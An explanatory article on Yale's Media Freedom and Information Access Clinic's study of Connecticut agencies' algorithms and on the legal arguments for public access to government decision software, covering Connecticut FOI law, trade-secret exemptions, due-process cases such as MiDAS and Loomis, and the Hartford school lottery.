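# Yale's Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic and the legal case for public access to government algorithms

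## What did the clinic find when it asked Connecticut agencies about their algorithms?

The Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic (MFIA) is a program at Yale Law School in which students, supervised by experienced lawyers, help journalists and watchdog groups get information from government. Government agencies use computer programs to help decide who gets a job interview, a school place or closer attention from a child-welfare worker. The clinic argues that the public should be able to learn how those programs work, what they cost and whether anyone has checked them. In 2021 it sent records requests to three state agencies in Connecticut, its home state, to learn these things about their programs. It received very little information, and it published the results in a white paper in January 2022.

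The clinic dates from 2009. Yale Law School, advertising a fellowship there for 2018, said that news organizations could no longer afford the lawsuits that reporting often depends on, and that the clinic took on such work for free. Its clients by then included The New York Times, The Guardian, the Associated Press, ProPublica and Human Rights Watch, along with individual reporters and activists. It was already suing for access to the algorithms that laboratories use to match DNA. Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law, and David Schulz, a veteran media litigator, ran it together at the time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile page, *David A. Schulz*, names Schulz as director, and Yale Law School's *Administration and Faculty* list for 2026–27 still includes Schulz as a clinical lecturer. The clinic therefore came to its study as an advocate for disclosure, and the Associated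 Press, whose report is one of the main accounts of the study, has been a client.

In government, an automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or gives a score or ranking to an official who does. Sruthi Venkatachalam, a student in the clinic, gave an example in CT Mirror (2022). Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, qualified in 2008 for 56 hours a week of help at home, the most the state allowed. At her annual reassessment in 2016, the state cut that to 32 hours. Her condition hadn't changed, but Arkansas had started using an algorithm to allocate care. Someone in her position would want to know which facts the program counted, how heavily it weighed them and whether it had made a mistake, but couldn't learn any of this from the number of hours.

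### How a records request works in Connecticut

Connecticut's Freedom of Information Act (the Connecticut FOI Act) gives the public access to the records of the state's public agencies unless an exemption applies. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies, so the clinic could not use it for these requests.

A requester first asks the agency that holds the record. Connecticut's statute on refusals, *Section 1-206*, ordinarily requires an official who denies a request to do so in writing within four business days. If the agency does not respond by then, the request counts as refused. The requester then has 30 days to complain to the Connecticut Freedom of Information Commission, which hears such disputes.

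The next steps are fairly informal compared with litigation. According to the commission's *Citizen's Guide* (2021), a staff member called an ombudsman first tries to settle the matter. If that fails, a hearing officer takes evidence from both sides, usually in a 90-minute slot. The agency has to prove that it acted properly, which matters when the person asking has never seen the software. The hearing officer then proposes findings and an order, and the commissioners vote in public to adopt, amend or reject them. They can order the agency to hand over the records and, if it had no reasonable grounds for refusing, fine the responsible official between $20 and $5,000 under the current statute. Whoever loses can appeal to the Superior Court, where a judge may read the disputed records in private.

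The commission is supposed to decide within a year of the complaint, but the whole process can take far longer. In *Long delays at Connecticut's Freedom of Information Commission* (2022), Kevin Kelly, the Republican leader in the state senate, told Connecticut Public about a 2016 request for communications on a health-insurance merger. The agency refused, the complaint ended up in court, and the documents came out four years later, which Kelly said was too late for them to be useful.

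### What the clinic asked for

The clinic sent requests to three state departments: Children and Families, which runs child welfare; Education; and Administrative Services, which handles state hiring. According to Inside Investigator's article *Government's use of algorithms subject of new report, pending legislation*, the clinic picked algorithms it already knew the departments used, and it wanted to find out what each one did, how the agency had acquired it, how it had been tested, and how much of this the public could learn under current disclosure law.

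No agency has a document that answers the last of these questions. The clinic could answer it only by making the requests and seeing how agencies responded, so a refusal was also a result. The clinic judged the replies "generally deficient across all four metrics."

### The child-welfare tool

Children and Families was the most forthcoming of the three. The Associated Press, in *Panel* (2023), reported that the department gave the clinic the "only complete" response, with basic information about an algorithm for identifying children at risk. Inside Investigator, working from the same white paper, reported that the clinic got no complete responses. The most likely explanation is that the two outlets meant different things by "complete". The department seems to have dealt with every part of the request, but it did not turn over the source code, the human-readable instructions that make up the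 program. It told the clinic that it did not have the code and that the code was a trade secret. Both answers can be true, but they leave a requester with no obvious next step, because the department would have no code to release even if the FOI Commission rejected the trade secret claim.

Eckerd Connects provided the tool, working with the company Mindshare Technology. David DesRoches, a journalism professor at Quinnipiac University, wrote in an opinion piece that Connecticut signed the contract in 2016 without competing bids and ended it in late 2019. Before the clinic asked about the tool, Michael Morisy (2016), in *Connecticut Department of Children and Families Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, had requested the software and algorithms from the same department in the contract's first year. The request's public page lists it as awaiting a response.

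When the Associated Press asked the department about the clinic's findings in 2023, a spokesperson pointed out that the clinic's 2021 request concerned an algorithm the department had stopped using in 2019 because it lacked staff. Two years after a contract ends, an agency may have fewer people who remember how an algorithm worked, but that doesn't explain why the department would lack a record of how well the tool performed while it was in use.

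The department also told the Associated Press that the algorithm was not intended to protect children or to prevent improper intervention by the agency. This is puzzling because the program was for spotting children at risk, and CT News Junkie's *Shedding Light on Algorithms* (2023), citing the clinic's report, gives its aim as reducing incidents in which a child suffers a life-threatening episode. The department may have meant that the tool only picked out cases for staff to review and triggered no action by itself. The Associated Press story does not include the department's account of the purpose. In another version of the story, Fox News' *Advisory panel rules Connecticut needs to further regulate state-used AI*, the department says only that it was reviewing the matter.

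Illinois's experience with a product from the same two companies helps explain why a discontinued tool still matters. In April 2017, a 17-month-old girl, Semaj Crosby, was reported missing in the Chicago area and then found dead in her home. Her family had been through as many as ten child-protection investigations. DesRoches, relying partly on reporting by the Chicago Tribune, wrote that the software had failed to predict her death and others, while wrongly marking 4,100 children as almost certain to die or be injured. Caseworkers could not keep up with the alerts. The head of the state's child-welfare agency, Beverly Walker, told the Tribune that the program "didn't seem to be predicting much," and Illinois dropped it. Connecticut kept its contract for more than two years after Semaj's death.

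How damning the figure of 4,100 is depends on what the software's output was. *The Civil Rights Implications of Algorithms* (2023), a report by the Connecticut Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, gives the same number but describes the cases as "high risk", which is much weaker than almost certain. The committee, a volunteer panel that advises a federal fact-finding agency, got the number from DesRoches's testimony, so it is not a second source. Deaths and severe injuries are rare, so any tool that looks for them will mostly flag children who never come to harm. The committee also heard that 95 percent of the cases a similar system flagged in Los Angeles did not end in severe injury or death. If, hypothetically, one case in a thousand ends that way overall, a list on which one in twenty does has fifty times the usual rate, and may be worth having if there are enough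 staff to work through it. But if a program rates thousands of children as nearly certain to be hurt and most of them are not, its ratings are wrong.

Telling these apart requires test results that show how often flagged and unflagged children later came to harm, and how the flags compared with caseworkers' own judgment. The clinic sought such results, among other things, when it asked how agencies had tested their algorithms. The Illinois record can't be used to answer the question for Connecticut, where the families, the data and the way staff used the scores may all have been different.

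### School places and state jobs

The Department of Education gave the clinic partial information about the algorithm it uses to assign students to schools in the Hartford area. CT News Junkie, citing the white paper, reported that the department had spent more than $650,000 to acquire what it called the Gale–Shapley deferred acceptance algorithm.

That is a strange purchase, because the method has been public since 1962, when the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published it. Each applicant ranks the schools. The program puts every applicant forward to their first choice, and a school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants go forward to their next choice, where they may displace someone the school was holding, and the rounds continue until no one is left to move. The money presumably paid for software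 and services built around the method. A Hartford parent still can't look up how the department sets the priorities or whether the program applies them correctly. The department had also refused requests from news organizations, including Connecticut Public, for the source code and an explanation of how the system worked, and by April 2023 the refusal was before the FOI Commission.

The clinic asked the Department of Administrative Services how it procured, used and assessed algorithms in hiring state employees and contractors. It received almost no information, but accounts of the department's response differ. The Associated Press reported that the department "provided no information". Venkatachalam wrote in May 2022 that the clinic waited months before the department refused on trade-secret grounds. Inside Investigator reported both that the department did not respond at all and that it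 used the trade-secret exemption to withhold most of the documents. It also reported that all three agencies had replied that their algorithms were proprietary.

"No response" there may mean no records rather than no letter. Or the department may have stayed silent for a long time before refusing, perhaps until after the white paper came out. The difference has limited legal importance, since an agency that misses the four-day deadline counts as having refused. In February 2023 the department told the Associated Press that it was "working on a response", most likely to the reporter's questions.

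### How far the findings reach

The clinic concluded that current disclosure rules do not let the public meaningfully oversee government algorithms, and that agencies do not adequately assess whether their algorithms are effective and reliable. The Associated Press quoted both conclusions. The clinic also described the agencies as "insufficiently aware of the potential problems posed by their algorithms" and unconcerned about the secrecy.

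The first conclusion has good support, at least for these three departments. A law school clinic that specializes in records requests asked about programs it already knew existed and still could not find out how they worked. A parent or a rejected job applicant would be unlikely to do better. Colleen Murphy, the executive director of the FOI Commission, provided some confirmation from outside the clinic. She told the advisory committee in December 2022 that state agencies had given the same two reasons for not disclosing algorithms. They said either that private companies ran the algorithms and the agency held no records, or that disclosure would expose the developer's trade secrets. The committee's findings are weaker corroboration, since it took testimony from Venkatachalam and drew on the white paper.

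The second conclusion is less well supported. When an agency answers a request but has no evaluation to offer, it is reasonable to suspect that nobody did one. When an agency withholds its documents, as Administrative Services did, an outsider can't tell whether an evaluation exists. A refusal letter is also weak evidence that officials are "unconcerned," since it may reflect a lawyer's caution or a clause in the vendor's contract. DesRoches went further than the clinic's quoted findings and accused the agencies of "flagrant violations" of the Connecticut FOI Act. That may be right, but it is one commentator's judgment, and the FOI Commission decides whether an agency broke the act.

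The study did not find that any of the three programs was biased or inaccurate, and it could not have without the code, the data or the test results. After four briefings on the subject, the advisory committee also did not identify a specific case of discrimination by a Connecticut algorithm. Because so little is on record, the lack of identified cases is almost no evidence of whether any exist.

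The clinic also asked only three agencies, which it chose because it knew they used algorithms, so its findings can't support a claim about Connecticut government in general, let alone other states. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, carried out a broader survey in Washington, D.C., where its researchers spent 14 months investigating 29 systems at about 20 agencies, according to GCN (2022). In Connecticut, the clinic could not have drawn a representative sample even with more time, because there was no known list to draw it from. David McGuire, who chaired the advisory committee, told Inside Investigator in 2023 that it was unclear whether the state could name all the agencies that used automated decision-making.

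## Why would the public have a legal right to see a government algorithm?

Lawyers who want an agency to reveal how its program works mostly rely on records law or the Constitution. Records law, which the clinic used for its 2021 requests, lets anyone ask for documents about public business. The constitutional argument, which has produced the best-known court victories, is based on procedural due process. Government must give people notice and a fair chance to respond before taking away their liberty or property, and they can't respond to a calculation they can't see.

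### What the Connecticut definition covers

Under the Connecticut FOI Act, the first question is whether a program, or some part of it, counts as a public record. Section 1-200(5) defines a public record as "any recorded data or information relating to the conduct of the public's business" that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, received or retained." The definition applies whether the information is handwritten, photographed or "recorded by any other method."

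An agency's contract with a software company is clearly a public record, since the agency received it, keeps it and spends public money under it. So is a training manual that tells caseworkers what to do with a score. A validation study, which compares a program's predictions with what later happened, is a public record if the agency carried it out or got a copy. If nobody did a study, the agency has nothing to release, because a records request covers only information that has already been recorded.

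Source code is recorded information, like a letter, so it fits the definition of a public record if agency staff wrote it or the vendor delivered a copy. So do a program's weights, the numbers that set how much each fact about a person counts. These may be in a spreadsheet if the program is a simple points system. If it learned from data, they are in a model file, which can also be copied and sent. The Pulitzer Center's toolkit for reporters who request algorithms includes a machine-learning model that arrived as a single file, ready to open in the statistics program RStudio. The request for training data produced only synthetic data, which is artificial data made to stand in for the real data. The example shows that releasing a model is practical, but Connecticut agencies may not have to do it, because a public record may still be exempt, for instance as a trade secret.

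Some agencies don't accept that records law covers algorithms. DesRoches, the Quinnipiac journalism professor, told the Connecticut Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that agencies take this view because most records laws don't mention algorithms. The argument is weak in Connecticut, where the definition of a public record doesn't mention emails or spreadsheets either. The act's trade-secret exemption also lists "programs" among the things an agency may withhold, which would be pointless if programs were never public records.

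The word "algorithm" still causes trouble in practice. DesRoches also testified that many government employees don't know whether or when they are using AI, and an official who gets a request for "your algorithms" may not recognize a scoring spreadsheet as one. A requester can avoid some of this by asking for the contract, the manual, the code and the test results. The committee wanted the legislature to amend the act to explicitly give access to data about agencies' use of algorithms. That would settle whether the act covers this data, but the current wording already looks broad enough.

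### When a company runs the system

An agency's refusal is harder to answer when it says it doesn't have the requested records because a private company runs the program, as Children and Families said about its source code. Agencies often do lack the code. As the Biden administration was ending, Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* reported that agencies had no access to the source code for more than 100 algorithms they used that could affect people's safety and rights.

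In Connecticut, an agency's lack of a copy doesn't settle whether code is a public record, because the verbs in the definition are alternatives. Information that an agency "used" can be a public record even if the agency never owned or retained it. A requester could argue that Children and Families used the code every time its staff acted on a score. The department could reply that the company used the code and the staff used only the score. The wording allows either reading, and the department's has some force because few people would say they had "used" the source code of a website they visited. On both readings, the scores are the department's records, as are any manuals or performance reports the company sent with them. The definition also covers information that an agency is entitled to copy under certain contracts, so the contract's terms can matter too.

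Another Connecticut statute, section 4d-33, has a broader definition of "public record" that could well cover a vendor's code, but it applies only to sections 4d-33 through 4d-39. The definition, which dates from 1997 and is reproduced in Pocket Law's *“Public record” defined*, includes information that a contractor "prepared, owned, used, received or retained" for work under a contract. A vendor's lawyer would point out that the FOI Act's general definition doesn't mention contractors' records, even though the legislature knew how to include them.

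Agencies still can't escape the act simply by outsourcing. The law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba notes in *Access to Algorithms* (2020) that Connecticut forbids contracts that impair the public's right to see public records. In 2005 a Connecticut court upheld a finding that a state health agency had broken the act by acquiring a contractor's computer system that impeded its compliance with records requests. That doesn't mean the system's own code was a public record, but an agency that buys a system it can't open up is taking a legal risk. In 2008 Wisconsin's Supreme Court likewise rejected local governments' attempt to avoid liability under that state's records law by handing the work to contractors. A requester can't go straight to the company, however, because records laws "do not directly reach" private vendors, as Bloch-Wehba wrote in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute,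 *Transparency's AI Problem*.

Federal law is less favorable to requesters on this point. FOIA covers records that an agency "controls", and Bloch-Wehba explains that courts look at what the record's creator intended, whether the agency can use and dispose of the record, and how far the agency has relied on it and made it part of its own system. Reliance is supposed to be decisive, which seems to favor someone requesting a program that makes decisions, but in 1996 a federal court held that a legal research database the Justice Department used under license was not an agency record. Bloch-Wehba argues that software at the core of government decisions is different and that FOIA should cover it whatever the license says. The argument is reasonable, but Bloch-Wehba acknowledged in 2020 that courts had rarely faced such a request.

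### What happened when researchers asked

Katherine Fink, a media scholar at Pace University, had already examined the laws, regulations, advisory opinions and court rulings on the disclosure of algorithms, and analyzed how federal agencies responded to FOIA requests for them. She found that both policy and practice were inconsistent. The same statute governed all of those requests, so one agency's refusal is poor evidence that the law requires refusal. Some of the variation could still be legitimate, because different exemptions may apply to a fraud detector and a benefits formula.

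Law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman ran a broader test at the state and local level. They filed dozens of requests across 23 states, according to MuckRock's *How to FOIA secret algorithms and White House summits*. Many governments said they had no relevant records, and others said contracts prevented them from releasing anything. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman concluded that governments had failed to provide meaningful transparency in almost every case.

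They also concluded that trade secrets, properly understood, were not the biggest obstacle, because the public can usually understand a predictive program without its code. People need a record of what the agency wanted the program to do, how it put the program into use and whether it checked the results. Often the agency has never written these things down, or the contractor has never told it enough to do so. This is the main weakness of the records-law argument, because even a very broad definition in section 1-200(5) could give a requester nothing if the agency bought a program and kept no notes. The clinic made a similar complaint in Connecticut, where its white paper, quoted by Inside Investigator, listed "the lack of information in the possession of the agency" first among the ways in which the three agencies' algorithms remained opaque.

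### Due process and Michigan's fraud accusations

A due-process claim can work even when an agency has kept no records, because the person can object to the agency's inability to explain its decision. But fewer people can bring one, because the Fourteenth Amendment protects life, liberty and property, and a person has to show that the state took one of these. Medicaid benefits count as property, as does a tenured teacher's job. A bonus may not. Bloch-Wehba cites a Tennessee case in which a federal court let a school board use a secret scoring model to deny bonuses, because a performance evaluation didn't give an employee a strong enough property interest.

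People affected by the programs the clinic asked about would have trouble meeting this requirement. Someone applying for a state job ordinarily has no property right to it, and a Hartford applicant probably has no property right to a seat at a particular school. Parents do have a liberty interest in keeping their children, but the Connecticut tool seems only to have picked out cases for staff to review. All of these people can still file a records request.

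Once a person has shown a protected interest, courts decide how much process the state owes by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits and argued that the government should have held a hearing first. The Court disagreed, after weighing three things:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
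2. the risk that the current procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of other safeguards;
3. the government's own interest, including what the extra safeguards would cost in money and administrative work.

Michigan's unemployment system shows how the test applies to software. In 2013 the state introduced MiDAS, a program for detecting fraud. Gilman writes in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that over two years it accused more than 40,000 people of fraud without any human involvement, and demanded repayment with 400 percent penalties. An audit later found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong.

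The private interest was large. Someone accused through MiDAS of wrongly collecting $3,000 would owe that money plus a $12,000 penalty, possibly while still out of work. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) links the system to bankruptcies and home foreclosures.

The risk of error was very high. Both articles use the 93 percent figure, which The Markup calls an error rate. It is the share of accusations that were false, not the share of all claims the program misjudged, but it is the relevant figure here because the accusations cost people money. Two simple safeguards would have helped: staff could have checked each case before the state demanded payment, and the notice could have explained which facts triggered the accusation. If the program had assigned a worker's wages to the wrong weeks, for example, the worker could have spotted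 the mistake from a one-page explanation. The source code would have helped much less, at least without an expert to read it. The second part of the test therefore strongly supports giving people reasons, but its support for giving them code is weaker.

On the other side, Michigan had a real interest in catching fraud without paying staff to look at every case, but that interest doesn't count for much when the savings come from accusing people who did nothing wrong. The test comes out heavily against the state. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people the system had accused to seek damages for violations of their due-process rights under the state constitution.

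The lawsuits revealed only part of how MiDAS worked. Ten years after the program started, The Markup found that lawyers fighting its decisions still didn't fully understand its design, and that they had learned most of what they did know from state and federal litigation.

### Why a secret score survived in Wisconsin but not in Houston

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence that a judge had imposed after seeing a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company wouldn't reveal how it calculated the score, and the defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that this stopped him from challenging its accuracy. The court upheld the sentence because the score was only advisory, the judge had other reasons for the decision, and Loomis could at least check the answers and records used to calculate the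 score. But it told judges to treat such scores with caution.

The result was different in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district used a program from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher improved students' test scores, and made it a goal to "exit" teachers who did badly. As Bloch-Wehba recounts, at least twelve teachers with continuing contracts lost their jobs under the policy. SAS treated the program as a trade secret, so even the district couldn't see how it worked. The teachers' expert inspected the code during the lawsuit and concluded that teachers could not "meaningfully verify" their scores.

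The federal judge refused to dismiss the procedural due-process claim before trial, but threw out a separate claim that the scores were so biased as to be irrational. He did not order SAS to publish anything, and accepted that the teachers had no constitutional right to put the company out of business. If the district couldn't explain its scores, the likely remedy was to stop firing people over them. A few months later the district settled, dropped the program and paid the union's legal fees, so no court made a final ruling that the scores were unconstitutional.

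A score that officials are formally free to disregard can still decide the outcome in practice. This blurs the usual distinction between the two cases, which is that the score was advice in Wisconsin and effectively the decision in Houston. Houston's teachers could go to a hearing, where an officer was formally free to disregard the score, but the judge wrote that it "beggars belief" that any officer would. A federal court in West Virginia met the same problem when disabled people challenged a secret formula that set their Medicaid budgets. Officials had a stated policy of allowing exceptions, but in practice they upheld the formula's results. One of the plaintiffs, a 27-year-old woman with cerebral palsy, had her budget cut from about $130,000 to about $72,000 and had to leave her family home.

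People don't always defer to software, though. Bloch-Wehba describes research by Megan Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky did override a pretrial risk tool, sometimes when the tool was right. So whether a score is only advisory is a question of fact, and an agency that calls its score advisory should be able to say how often its staff depart from it. Any figures the agency has recorded on this are public records too.

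In West Virginia, the court objected that the state had revealed neither the factors in the formula nor their weights, and stopped the state from using it. The state replaced the formula with a table of clearly identified variables that it promised to make public, and the court lifted its order in 2018. This is probably the best result for transparency from a due process case. It suggests that a state can sometimes keep consistent rules without exposing a vendor's secrets, by writing its own rules and publishing them.

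The clinic did little to develop this constitutional argument. In September 2022 Venkatachalam told the advisory committee about a sentencing case that is evidently *Loomis*, though the committee's report doesn't name it. According to the report, the court protected the algorithm as a trade secret and found no due-process violation because the judge made the final decision. The committee treated the ruling as support for agencies that withhold algorithms under the trade-secret exemption. This goes too far, because Loomis was challenging a sentence, not the denial of a records request.

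Venkatachalam's CT Mirror article starts with Tammy Dobbs, whose home care was cut. Her case is a natural one for due process, but the article calls what happened "intuitively unfair" and argues for better policy without using constitutional doctrine. The Arkansas Supreme Court didn't rely on the Constitution either when it held in 2017 that the state had broken its administrative-procedure law by failing to notify Medicaid recipients of the new automated method. Bloch-Wehba, who built on earlier work by scholars such as Danielle Citron, deserves most of the credit for connecting such cases to public access. Bloch-Wehba did have ties to people around the clinic, as an affiliated fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project who thanked Balkin, then one of the clinic's directors, for comments.

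### Access for one person or for everyone

A person can win a due-process case without the public learning anything new about the algorithm. The constitutional right belongs to the person who stands to lose something, and a court can satisfy it by letting that person's lawyers and experts inspect the program under a confidentiality order. In Houston, the teachers' side could inspect the SAS code but not share it. When the union posted about the expert's conclusions on its website, SAS asked the court to hold the union in contempt, even though the post contained no trade secrets. The judge refused, saying SAS's reading of the order would "inhibit legitimate discussion about the lawsuit."

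Bloch-Wehba calls this "atomized disclosure" and thinks it wastes effort and keeps the public out. The breathalyzer company Dräger will show its source code in any criminal case under such an order, so each defense team has to examine the same code separately. When two experts described flaws in the code at a convention of lawyers who handle drunk-driving cases, Dräger accused them of defamation. An error in a program like this could affect thousands of people, most of whom will never hire an expert.

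Bloch-Wehba accepts that there can be good reasons for confidentiality, since a Medicaid case may involve private medical information and people might game a system if they knew exactly how it worked. But the medical information is a reason to withhold a patient's file, not the formula. Gaming is a more serious concern for a fraud detector than for a program that sets home-care hours by the severity of a person's disability, which the person can't easily change.

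Bloch-Wehba also suggests a First Amendment argument for access to algorithms used in court. The press and public have a constitutional right to attend bail and sentencing hearings, and Bloch-Wehba argues that a secret score undermines that right because spectators can watch a judge rely on a number without learning where it came from. This argument could help people seeking access to a program like COMPAS, but it would help less with a hiring tool or a school lottery because the cases Bloch-Wehba relies on are about court proceedings.

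When people with disabilities in Idaho sued over their Medicaid budgets, the state offered to reveal how it set them if the plaintiffs promised not to discuss the method outside their appeals. They refused, and they had an unusually strong argument because federal Medicaid law required the method to be "open to public inspection." The state eventually agreed to give the budget tool and its supporting documents to anyone in the program who asked, and to make most of the same material available to everyone else under Idaho's public records law.

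## Can an agency keep an algorithm secret as a trade secret?

A Connecticut agency can sometimes keep an algorithm secret as a trade secret, but it has to show that the information has economic value because other people don't know it. In 2023, the state's Freedom of Information Commission ruled that the education department hadn't shown this for the formula behind the Hartford-area school lottery. The department has still kept the formula secret because a court later accepted a different reason for withholding it. The court found that the lottery is part of a school desegregation case that began in 1989 and isn't over.

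The dispute started in April 2021, when the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman asked the department for records about the automated systems it uses in school lotteries. According to Inside Investigator, she wanted to know what data the lotteries use and how the department weights it. She also asked for the source code, documents validating the procedures, training materials and correspondence about the lotteries' benefits and drawbacks. The department released some records and withheld others as trade secrets.

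This was almost certainly one of the clinic's cases. The clinic was studying the same department that year and asking it similar questions. The Connecticut Freedom of Information Commission's *Notice of Special Meetings* (2023) doesn't name the clinic, but it lists its director, David Schulz, as appearing for Solow-Niederman at the April 25, 2023 hearing with a law student intern, Jonathan Gibson.

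### What parents can't see

The department uses Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance method. A small example shows why knowing the method doesn't tell parents much.

Suppose North School and South School have one seat each, and three children apply. Ana and Ben both rank North first and South second. Cara ranks South first and North second. Ben lives closest to both schools, Cara is next and Ana lives farthest away, but Ana has a brother at North. Both schools give priority to siblings and rank everyone else by distance.

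1. Ana and Ben apply to North, which holds its seat for Ana because of her brother and rejects Ben. Cara applies to South, which holds its seat for her.
2. Ben applies to South. He lives closer than Cara, so South takes him and rejects her.
3. Cara applies to North, but Ana still has priority there. Cara has no more schools on her list and ends up without a seat.

If the schools instead rank distance above siblings, North takes Ben and rejects Ana. Ana then applies to South, which rejects her too because Cara lives closer. The children's lists and the method are the same as before, but because the schools changed one priority, Ana is left without a seat instead of Cara.

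In written answers to software suppliers, the Connecticut State Department of Education disclosed the kinds of priorities it uses, including siblings, family ties to staff, town, neighborhood and distance from the school. It added that the rules vary by school, program and operator. It hasn't disclosed how much each factor counts. CT Mirror (2018) reported that the state gave families neither the formula nor the results of past lotteries, so they had little way to judge their chances.

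One setting can make a big difference in the real lottery too. In June 2017 the director of the office that runs it explained an earlier version in court, according to the transcript in the Connecticut Superior Court's *Milo Sheff, et al v. William A. O'Neill, et al* (2017). Schools wanted more "reduced isolation" students, which in practice mostly meant white and Asian students. To find them without looking at any individual's race, the computer sorted suburban applicants by town and put the students from each town in random order. It could start with either the towns that sent the smallest share of their students to magnet schools or the towns where reduced-isolation students made up the largest share of applicants to that school and grade. The director said that for a school taking 20 students, the second option might produce 13 reduced-isolation students, compared with eight under the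 first.

### What the trade-secret exemption requires

Section 1-210(b)(5) of the Connecticut FOI Act has two parts. Part (A) protects trade secrets, and its examples include formulas, programs, methods and customer lists. The information has to meet both of these conditions:

- it has independent economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means;
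- the holder makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

The statute joins the two conditions with "and". Inside Investigator's story on the case uses "or", which would make the exemption much broader. Part (B) protects commercial or financial information that someone gives in confidence, as long as no statute requires them to give it. This part doesn't require proof of economic value.

The placement algorithm is the kind of information that part (A) lists, since it is a formula that runs as a program. The department could probably also show reasonable efforts at secrecy, because it strictly limits access. But the commission found that the department got no independent economic value from keeping the algorithm confidential, and that the students whom the lottery placed would get no economic value from knowing the weights.

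That seems right. A soft-drink recipe is a trade secret because a rival could use it to sell the same drink. The education department has no rival running another Hartford-area lottery, and it doesn't sell the seats.

The commission couldn't say that public agencies never have trade secrets, because it had already lost that argument in court. It had ordered the University of Connecticut to release four databases, which covered groups such as season-ticket holders and library donors, according to Midpage's *University of Connecticut v. Freedom of Information Commission* (2012). A trial court held that a university can create a trade secret, as Justia's *Univ. of Conn. v. Freedom of Info. Comm'n* recounts, and the state Supreme Court agreed in 2012. But a university competes for ticket buyers and donors, and another theater or charity could use its lists to approach them. The education department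 could point to no similar competition.

The department's best reply may be that a seat at a good magnet school is worth a lot to a family, perhaps as much as years of private-school fees, so the weights would have economic value to a family if knowing them helped it win a seat. But this value has little to do with trade secrecy, because the department offers the same number of seats whoever gets them and doesn't lose money when a well-informed family wins one.

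Part (B) would have fit poorly too. A rule that favors siblings isn't commercial information. The department also wrote the placement rules itself and gave them to its software company, so it can't easily claim to have received them from the company in confidence.

On June 7, 2023, the commissioners voted 5–0 to adopt the hearing officer's report (Mayo, 2023, *Minutes of the Commission's special meeting of June 7, 2023*). At the department's request, they then voted 5–0 to delay enforcement until the department had completed the steps for an appeal. By late July, the appeal was before the Superior Court in New Britain (Connecticut Freedom of Information Commission, 2023).

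### When a company owns the secret

A vendor can have a much stronger trade-secret claim than an agency. The department's director testified in 2017 that the state ran the lottery without outside contractors. By the time the commission ruled, the department was writing the placement rules and Blenderbox, a company that sells digital services to governments, was coding them into the lottery software. Blenderbox has competitors that might want to see how its software works. The commission's reasons for rejecting the department's claim wouldn't necessarily defeat a claim by Blenderbox over its own code.

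A 2023 New York decision, *Rayner v New York State Dept. of Corr. & Community Supervision*, gives an example of a vendor's trade-secret claim. Someone had sued the state prison department for information about its version of COMPAS, the risk-scoring program from *Loomis*. The vendor, equivant, asked to join the case to protect its trade secrets. The statistician who leads equivant's research on COMPAS swore that the program's formulas, algorithms and scales were trade secrets, along with the data it uses to compare one person's score with other people's. Equivant sells COMPAS and a competitor could copy it, so the company had a more plausible claim to economic value than a department that assigns school seats.

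Still, a vendor's secret shouldn't cover everything connected with its product. If an agency decides that siblings come before neighbors, the vendor doesn't own that decision just because it wrote the code that applies it. A report on how often a program makes mistakes may embarrass its maker, but it usually won't help a rival build a better one. The agencies in the clinic's study took a much broader view, claiming that releasing even "supporting documentation" would violate the developer's rights, according to Inside Investigator. That might be true of a detailed design document, but it is hard to believe of a training manual that tells staff what to do with a score.

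Agencies also need evidence for trade secret claims. The Connecticut Freedom of Information Commission sent one case back to its hearing officer so that the state's health insurance exchange could offer more evidence that its cost information was a trade secret, according to the commission's *Final Decision FIC2014-501* (2015). Concern about exposing software doesn't always justify withholding other records. The Connecticut Appellate Court (2024) ruled against officials who had this concern, noting that they could develop their own way of retrieving the records.

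Federal law is now more favorable to vendors. FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and also confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a person or company. For decades, many courts asked whether releasing such commercial or financial information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had requested the amounts individual stores received from the food-stamp program. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A vendor can often meet that standard without showing that a competitor would benefit. Exemption 4 still wouldn't cover placement rules that a federal agency wrote itself, because the agency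 wouldn't have obtained them from anyone else.

### Would publishing the rules do any harm?

Vendors reasonably worry about protecting their investment. A company might spend years developing a program, only for a competitor to get the code by filing a records request. Copyright would stop the competitor from reselling the code, but not from learning how it works. In Hartford, though, the method is public and the department sets the priorities. Blenderbox presumably invested in things like the application website and the software that tracks offers, and the department could publish its weights without revealing any of that.

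People might game an algorithm even when an agency writes all the rules itself. The school lottery now takes socioeconomic factors into account. If better-off parents learned which neighborhoods gave a child the best chance, some might use a grandparent's address, and a poorer child could lose a seat. Publishing the exact weights would make this easier. But parents already know that addresses matter, and the department has to check them whether or not it publishes the weights. Other priorities, such as having an older sister at the school, are hard to fake.

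Parents might also try to game the order in which they list schools. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 that under deferred acceptance, applicants can't get a better result by lying about their preferences. In the first version of the example, Cara would still have ended up without a seat if she had listed North first. But the guarantee depends on applicants being able to list every school they would accept, and in 2017 Hartford-area families could choose only five options from more than 40 schools. With that limit, parents have to guess which schools their child could realistically get into, and secrecy favors families with good contacts over those who have only the official brochure.

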